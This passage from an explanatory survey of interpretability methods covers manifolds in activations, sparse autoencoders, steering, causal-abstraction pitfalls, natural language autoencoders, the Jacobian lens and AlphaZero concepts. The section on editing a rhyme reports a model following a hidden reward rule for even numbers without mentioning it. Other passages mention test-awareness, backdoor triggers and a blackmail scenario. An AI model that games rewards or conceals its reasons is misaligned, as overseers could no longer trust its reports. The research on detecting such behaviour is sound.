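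If an activation encodes both a weekday and a month, each on its own circle, the activations for all the combinations form the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops and a hollow space inside. With ten concepts at once, nobody could collect enough activations to cover all the combinations.

### When two networks have the same shape

Comparing two networks raises the problem of which differences to ignore. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, for example, so reordering them shouldn't count as a change. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, borrow their answer from the statistical study of shapes. Give both networks the same $m$ inputs and write their activations as the rows of two tables, $X$ and $Y$. The distance between the networks is whatever difference remains after the best allowed adjustment $T$:

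$$d(X,Y)=\min_{T}\ \lVert X-YT\rVert.$$

The result depends on which adjustments are allowed. Suppose network A places the four seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Network B has the same square rotated by 45°, and network C has A's square stretched to twice its width.

| Allowed adjustment | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 1.53 | 1.41 |
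| Rotations and reflections | 0 | 1.41 |
| Any reversible linear change | 0 | 0 |

The right row depends on the purpose. Someone who cares what individual neurons do should allow only reordering. Allowing any linear change makes sense if later layers can undo a stretch, but it hides the fact that C separates two of the seasons more strongly than the others.

Williams and colleagues also require distances to satisfy the triangle inequality, which common similarity scores violate. Take three networks whose representations are at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°. If we define distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart and the outer pair is 1 apart, so the route through the middle network is shorter than the direct one. Using the angle itself as the distance fixes this, because 45° and 45° add up to 90°. Taking the angle instead of the cosine also turns an older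 correlation-based score into a true metric. The triangle inequality matters when researchers sort thousands of networks into groups, because two networks that are both close to a third should be reasonably close to each other.

Shape metrics need many inputs. If there are no more inputs than neurons, a linear transformation can usually match any set of activations to any other exactly, so all networks look alike. Even with a more restricted set of transformations, one of the distances Williams and colleagues measured was still rising after 10,000 images. Like RSA, these metrics compare layouts using straight-line distances, so they can also give misleading results for rippled curves.

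### A circle in a sparse dictionary

PCA, Isomap and persistent homology all treat a cloud of activations as one object, but an activation usually records many things at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a model of activations that allows for this, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}f_i(m_i).$$

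Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in an input, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. The activation for "a hot Tuesday in May" might be the sum of a point on a temperature curve, a point on the weekday circle and a point on the circle of months. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks fit the model exactly.

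Describing activations by their closeness to typical examples would be wasteful, because activations are sums of parts. Each example would represent a whole combination, so seven weekdays and ten temperatures would need 70 examples. Storing the parts separately and adding them would take only 17 entries. SAEs add their entries in this way, which makes them more promising for separating the manifolds.

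An SAE can represent a circle in more than one way. Suppose four of its entries point east, north, west and south. Every point on the circle is then an exact sum of non-negative amounts of at most two entries. The point at 30°, for example, is 0.87 of east plus 0.5 of north. Alternatively, twelve entries could each point to the middle of a 30° stretch, with only the nearest one active. The reconstruction error then reaches $\sin15°\approx0.26$ at the edges of each stretch. With 36 entries, the largest error falls to 0.09. So a large dictionary and a strict limit on active entries both favour local detectors, which are each active on only one stretch of the circle.

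Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE has "captured" a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries reconstructs all of it. The group should be no larger than the number of flat dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. (Two entries are enough if the SAE also subtracts a constant, so that the amounts stay positive.) In "tiling", different entries cover different regions instead. Tiling is called "shattering" when the regions barely overlap, as with the twelve detectors, and "dilution" when several overlapping entries are active at each point and no small group covers the whole manifold. If each of the twelve detectors covered 90° instead of 30°, three would typically be active at once, and the circle would be diluted.

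They prove that capture will happen if the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span the manifold's $k$ dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two entries have a cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a circle this limit is 1/3, so entries have to be at least about 70° apart. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active entries, whereas a real SAE has to learn its own.

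### Forty-eight hidden shapes

To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations from known shapes. They made six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, and gave each of the 48 shapes a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every sample was the sum of points from four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 entries on two million samples, varying the number of active entries from 3 to 25. Then they measured how well a few entries could reconstruct each shape.

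The SAE captured the shapes best with about four active entries. With fewer, it shattered them across unrelated groups of entries, and with many more it diluted them. The best value is a little surprising, because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average, so capturing them fully should take more than four active entries. It matches the number of shapes in each sample, and it may not carry over to other mixtures.

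In real activations, nobody knows in advance how many entries a manifold needs. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, with up to 65,536 entries, on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then checked how well groups of entries reconstructed manifolds for concepts such as colour, age, temperature and weekday. The reconstructions kept improving long after the number of entries exceeded the manifold's dimensions, so the SAEs had diluted the manifolds across extra entries. When the concept was the year, most SAEs had some entries that followed the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

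Individual entries also varied from one SAE to another. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs only on activations from a given manifold, the SAEs agreed closely. Researchers have often complained that SAE entries change from one training run to the next. This result suggests that some of that change is harmless, like drawing different grid lines on the same map.

Dilution makes the entries hard to interpret one at a time. Goodfire listed the 23 SAE entries that reconstruct its curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". An automated system had labelled each entry separately, which is often how interpretability researchers label them. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, the triangle in geometry and the boundaries between XML tags. Many of the others mention words containing "or", so an attentive reader might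 suspect a connection to spelling. The list would not be enough to infer a graded scale of sounds, because each label describes only a small part of the curve.

### Regrouping the entries

To recover a manifold from a diluted SAE, researchers have to identify which entries belong together. Grouping entries that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did when they found the weekday circle, can miss some that belong together. East and north have a cosine similarity of 0, and east and west have −1, although all three describe the same circle. Counting how often two entries are active together can also mislead, because entries that are nearly always active co-occur with all the others.

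Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Set $s_i$ to 1 if entry $i$ is active and to −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each entry is active on its own. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two entries once the rest of the pattern is taken into account. With only two entries, it is

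$$J=\frac14\ln\frac{P(\text{both active})\,P(\text{neither active})}{P(\text{only the first})\,P(\text{only the second})}.$$

Suppose two entries are each active on 90% of inputs, independently of each other. They are active together on 81% of inputs, but their coupling is zero. Two entries that are each active on only 2% of inputs, and together on 1%, have a coupling of about 1.14.

Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, because the same entries are active everywhere on the manifold. Shattered manifolds should produce negative couplings, because an entry for one region is inactive in the others. Dilution gives a mixture of both. The method therefore groups entries by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, and then uses PCA to check whether each group's activity has only a few dimensions.

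On Llama, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected one that tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes. This is a good example of finding a shape before knowing what it represents, though this one turned out to be easy to name. The evidence that couplings work better than other measures is weak, since the comparison used only nine entries from three known manifolds, and a simpler measure of how often one entry is active given another did about as well. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because entries that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* says the company is working on new designs that look for manifolds directly.

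### Steering along a curve

A recovered shape may have no effect on what the model does. One test is to move an activation along the shape, check whether the output changes correspondingly, and compare the result with moving the activation in a straight line.

On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two points separated by an angle $\phi$ is $\cos(\phi/2)$ from the centre. For Monday and Thursday this distance is 0.22, so the activation at the midpoint is near the centre of the weekday circle and does not clearly represent any day. Such activations never occurred in training, so the model's later layers may not process them sensibly.

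Goodfire similarly explains the garbled images and the jumping car in its valley model. The straight lines pass through what seem to be voids in activation space that the model can't handle. Some lines also cross another part of the curve, so the car appears at the position which that part represents.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the test to language. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's outputs, treating each set of probabilities over the possible answers as a point. Then they steered the model from one answer to another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

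| Task | Match with output distances, along the curve | Match, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The matches are correlations between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of outputs. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that the most likely next words were sometimes not days.

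Steering along the curve had a built-in advantage, because the curve passes through the averages for all the answers in between, which produce normal outputs. To avoid this, Wurgaft and colleagues worked in reverse. They chose a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the curve. The resulting paths bent much as the curve does. For weekdays, the curve fit them with an $R^2$ of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

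The method also works in two dimensions. In one experiment, Llama learned the layout of a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words from a prompt consisting of a random walk on the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the resulting surface moved the model's position up or down the grid, with little sideways movement. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a related study by Sarfati and colleagues (2026), who gave a language model a series of integers and steered its estimate of their average along a curve.

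The most striking result is from the car model, where distances along the curve of activations had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve of outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the predicted images are better evidence, because the researchers computed this model's "outputs" from how close an activation was to the average for each position, so the two curves were bound to resemble each other.

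The smooth changes in the weekday experiment may also depend on the layer, since Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28 of 32, while Gupta and colleagues saw stepwise changes when they steered in earlier layers. In all the language tasks, the answer was itself a value of the concept, such as a weekday. Wurgaft and colleagues note that nobody has shown the same for concepts such as flattery or refusal, which affect the output less directly.

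### Probes that learn too much

More flexible methods can recover more complicated shapes, but they can also find shapes that the model doesn't use. This problem first came up with probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise its training labels, and its success then shows little about the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. Researchers give each word a random label, train the same kind of probe to predict the random labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's "selectivity". Suppose a flexible probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a linear one scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is less accurate, but its result is more informative because its selectivity is 25 points rather than 5.

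Selectivity shows that a probe is picking up a real regularity, but not that the network uses it. Causal abstraction was meant to test whether it does. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as "work out which name is repeated", and look for the part of the activation that holds the result of that step. They test this by running the network on two inputs, copying that part from one run to the other, and checking whether the output changes as it would if they had swapped the intermediate result in the algorithm. Since the relevant part may not line up with individual neurons, they first transform the activation with a reversible "alignment map", trained to make the test succeed.

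In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, this test can succeed for any algorithm and any network that gives the right answers. Different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the inputs from their activations and compute what the algorithm would output. It can then make the swap produce an activation that leads the network to give that output. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, the test's success is not evidence that the network does.

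This also happens in practice. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With flexible maps, the test succeeded perfectly on untrained language models with random weights. It also succeeded on small trained models that can't do the task.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, the success of the test with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but admit that they can't justify the restriction formally. Linear maps may miss things that a model stores nonlinearly, though they may miss little in language models so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained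 large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. A circular representation doesn't count as nonlinear here, because the circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out.

Testing on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A map that had captured the model's own procedure should have worked on the new names too.

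A later paper shows that linear maps aren't safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, and looked for a "carry the one" signal. A simplified version of their argument uses two numbers from the activation. The first, $c$, is 1 if the sum involves a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second, $t$, is normally 0. Pushing it to 2 raises the answer by ten, and pushing it to −2 lowers it by ten. Now re-express the pair as

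$$u=c,\qquad w=t-c.$$

This map is linear and reversible. For 27 + 64, which needs a carry, $c=1$ and $t=0$, so $u=1$ and $w=-1$. Copying in $u=-1$ from a sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11, and converting back gives $t=w+u=-2$. The answer drops from 91 to 81, just as it would if the carry were deleted. The test therefore succeeds even though the network doesn't use $c$.

Something like this seems to happen in Llama. A two-dimensional part of the activation passed the swapping test well, but deleting it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. The paper also suggests checking where ordinary inputs lie. For a feature the model really uses, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, inputs already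 lie in the region that produces the matching output. For the false carry signal, all inputs lie in a neutral zone, and only the swap pushes them out of it.

### More than one set of factors

Without interventions, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the underlying factors. Suppose two independent factors, $x$ and $y$, each follow a standard bell curve, and we rotate every point around the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) moves to (0.54, 0.84) and the point (2, 0) moves to (−0.83, 1.82), so increasing $x$ alone now traces a spiral. But the rotation doesn't change how many points there are at each distance or how evenly they spread around the origin. The new coordinates therefore also follow independent standard bell curves, and no amount of data could show which pair was the original.

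Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that this problem is general, because independence isn't enough to identify factors that any smooth nonlinear function could have mixed. Researchers have to add an assumption, for instance that the mixing is linear and the factors don't follow bell curves, or that the data come with a time order. Time order can help if $x$ often changes while $y$ stays the same, because the original coordinates will then show one factor changing at a time and the swirled ones usually won't.

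Interventions can also distinguish between the two coordinate systems. If the later layers of a network depend only on $x$, moving an activation along $y$ won't affect the output, whereas moving it along either swirled coordinate usually will. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a simpler causal model agree under all the corresponding interventions, this doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. For that, researchers also need to match each variable to its own part of the network.

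In reply to the 2025 proof about alignment maps, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest another restriction. The map could be curved, but it would have to follow a manifold fitted to naturally occurring activations. This rules out maps that succeed by sending the network into states it never visits. It may not exclude every false feature, because, as *Parasite Features* notes, a swap can also produce an activation that the model does visit, but for different inputs. The restriction also depends on fitting the right manifold. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues knew the correct order of the values before they fitted the curve, and they say that an unsupervised method would make the approach much more widely applicable.

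## Putting a representation into words, or learning its concept

After recovering a shape from a cloud of activations, a researcher still has to work out what the shape represents. A more direct approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, which Anthropic has used to check new Claude models before releasing them.

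### From an activation to a text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ at a point where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction $R(z)$:

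$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because training makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

To score an NLA, the researchers compare its error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which works like the $R^2$ of a probe:

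$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Before any training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model doesn't normally receive an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both halves preliminary training. Claude Opus 4.5 read fragments of text and described what a language model would probably take into account as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

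Nothing in $L$ requires the description to be readable or true. Let $\pi$ be any reversible way of recoding texts, such as swapping the words "dog" and "recipe" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer recodes all its descriptions and the reconstructor undoes the recoding, the reconstruction is the same as before:

$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big)=R(z).$$

An NLA that described every dog as a recipe could therefore get a perfect score. Readable text depends on the warm start and on a penalty for moving the verbalizer too far from its earlier behaviour. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

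Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. These tests wouldn't catch the swap of dogs and recipes, though, because a French translation would contain the same false statement.

### Editing a rhyme

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end the next line of the couplet with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

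The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two activations, and added a multiple of it to the model's own activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The failures may be because the plan for the rhyme matters more at another layer or is spread across several tokens.

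One worry about this test is that any push towards "mouse" might make the word more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also contained a scoring rule that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't tell it to. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, but the behaviour itself varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

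### False details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. For Opus 4.6, roughly 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about finer details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions mainly for their themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. They could check only claims about the input text, so they could not check an NLA's claim that a model suspects it is being tested.

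Even so, NLAs can point researchers towards things they hadn't thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that suggested it. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" in the question with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

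An independent group used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to test how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They first added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The main training removed this sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without improving the reconstruction.

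The group then asked Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start. They had another Claude model score the claims in the resulting NLA's descriptions, with partial credit for partly true ones.

| Qwen NLA | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
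| True claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with almost the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. The main training also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. One likely reason for the similar FVEs is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each description about the end of the text still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to use, as in the swap of dogs and recipes.

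These NLAs were small, and the one for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, so the result may not carry over to larger models. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61). A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. Similarly, a successful swapping test is poor evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm if the alignment map is flexible enough.

### Asking about an activation

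An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about a model's activations, such as what language a text is in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers train the oracle on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction set the assistant's topic. These training questions cover only a small part of what activations might contain, so an oracle has to generalise far beyond them to be useful.

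When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simply rewording the questions moved scores up or down by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated reason about making brand names memorable. A question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian could say yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an NLA is given no such question. Like a probe, an oracle also depends on someone thinking of the right question.

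NLAs are also limited for map-like representations because they describe one activation at a time, so they don't show how the activations for different inputs are arranged. For the weekday circle, an NLA might produce seven descriptions that each mention the right day without revealing that the days form a circle.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs no second language model. Its Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

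A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it records how much each number in the network's last layer would change if each number in an earlier activation changed slightly. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 samples of text, and over every position $t$ and every position $t'$ from there onwards:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

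The averaging separates what an activation generally inclines the model to say from its effect in a single context. Suppose pushing an activation in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts, but raises the score for "eight" by 3 in only one of them, which asks about legs. The averages are 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the lens ranks "spider" first.

To read an activation $h$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale the result and apply $W_U$, the table that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token:

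$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h).$$

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates. It works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The Jacobian lens works in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but its lists are also mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network.

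Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

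### A small part of the activation

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions might produce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a positive number. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set.

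The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a J-space part, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two items put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders at equal strength.

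To find out what else depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token across a range of layers. They spared words the model was already likely to say next, to avoid blocking the answer itself. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding an answer in a passage. With the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to nearly zero. Translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below the level of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

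A model can draw on the J-space for a piece of information in one task and get the same information from elsewhere in another. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its "Spanish" and "French" directions. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

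The separation was even clearer with the length of a line of text. When the model was continuing a passage and breaking its lines at the usual width, no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty places in the prompt. Swapping the counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where it broke the lines.

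### Concepts without a single token

A token is often only part of a word, so the lens can miss ordinary concepts. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader has to guess the rest, and may not realise that several tokens belong to one idea. The list also doesn't show how its items relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to a fact about spiders or to three separate thoughts. Chalmers described a similar loss for lists of active concepts.

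Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried two extensions. For the first, they chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that lead up to each word without using it. They then averaged the model's activations at the ends of each word's passages to get a direction for that word. This method handled long words about as well as short ones, but it could find only words on the list. It also sometimes showed the final answer too early, in place of the intermediate step.

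The second extension trains another model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to approximately the activation. On an email in a fictional blackmail scenario, it produced the phrase "blackmail him by revealing", whereas the original lens had shown only "black". In Haiku 4.5, these phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in rescaled activations. Both extensions still describe activations using only existing words.

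### What the remainder could be

If the J-space holds at most a tenth of the variance, there are more ordinary explanations for the other nine tenths than that they are beyond human understanding. Some of the variance may be noise that makes no difference to anything the model does. It can't all be noise, because the model still wrote fluent text and answered many questions after the researchers removed the most active J-space directions.

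Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be routine processing. Even in the layers where the J-space and SAE entries matched best, only about 15% of the entries lined up well with a few word directions. The rest mostly dealt with grammar and bookkeeping. One responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, which is easy to understand but which a model is unlikely to need a word for.

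Other parts hold familiar content in a form that the lens can't read. For example, an earlier Claude model represented the character count along a curve through six dimensions. In another experiment, researchers told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" became more prominent in the lens output, but the output of a probe that excluded the J-space part of the activation barely changed. Real Python code did change the probe's output. The model evidently represents the code's actual language separately from the word it was told to think about.

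Some of what is left could be alien content. The top words in the lens occasionally make no sense to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who don't know whether they come from noise in the averaging, concepts that have no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. A list of unrelated words would look much the same in all three cases.

At first sight, NLAs narrow the possibilities, because a description in words recovers 60% to 80% of the variance. But a description can help to recover something that it doesn't mention. Suppose an activation records some property $u$ that nobody has a name for, with $u=1$ when it is present and $u=-1$ when it is absent. Half of all texts are recipes, and the property is present in 90% of recipes and 10% of other texts. On reading "recipe", the reconstructor's best guess is the average value for recipes:

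$$0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8.$$

For other texts, its best guess is −0.8. The variance of $u$ is 1 and the remaining error is $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so the word "recipe" recovers 64% of the variance in a property that it doesn't describe. The FVE would look respectable, and nothing in the description would show that anything was missing.

The unexplained 20% to 40% is just as ambiguous. The description may have been too short, since it has to fit within 500 tokens, or the reconstructor may have misread it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. A model with a backdoor (a hidden response to some trigger) might be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The trigger could be ordinary, so a model's inability to express something doesn't show that it is alien either.

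So neither method alone can distinguish between noise, routine processing, a format people have not yet learned to read, and alien content. Deleting part of an activation can show whether the model uses it. Looking for a shape and testing it on texts constructed for the purpose can reveal an unfamiliar format, as happened with the character count. If part of the activation affects the model's output and people still cannot describe it after these tests, they could try to learn the concept themselves.

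### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can learn a category from examples before they have a word for it. Cappelen and Dever suggested that people could learn the unnamed category in their data-mining story this way, and AlphaZero made it possible to try the approach with chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts behind AlphaZero's plans rather than testing for concepts that chess players had already named.

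From AlphaZero's search for a move, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that set them apart. For a plan that increases some quality of the position, they required

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^+$ is the activation along the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ is the activation along a rejected one. For a plan that avoids something, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions with few nonzero entries. To avoid simple ideas that the network had learned early, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on chess's Elo rating scale, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one.

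They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, picking a version that rarely chose the same move as the final version in such positions. They checked whether this student chose the final version's moves in new examples of the concept, and whether it learned more than when it was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

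The last filter was for novelty. The researchers gave the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games by top human players. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied. The researchers kept a concept only if the main directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the human games, no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

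Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, four per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Puzzles in each test |
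|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. A larger problem is that no comparison group studied other positions from AlphaZero's games, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

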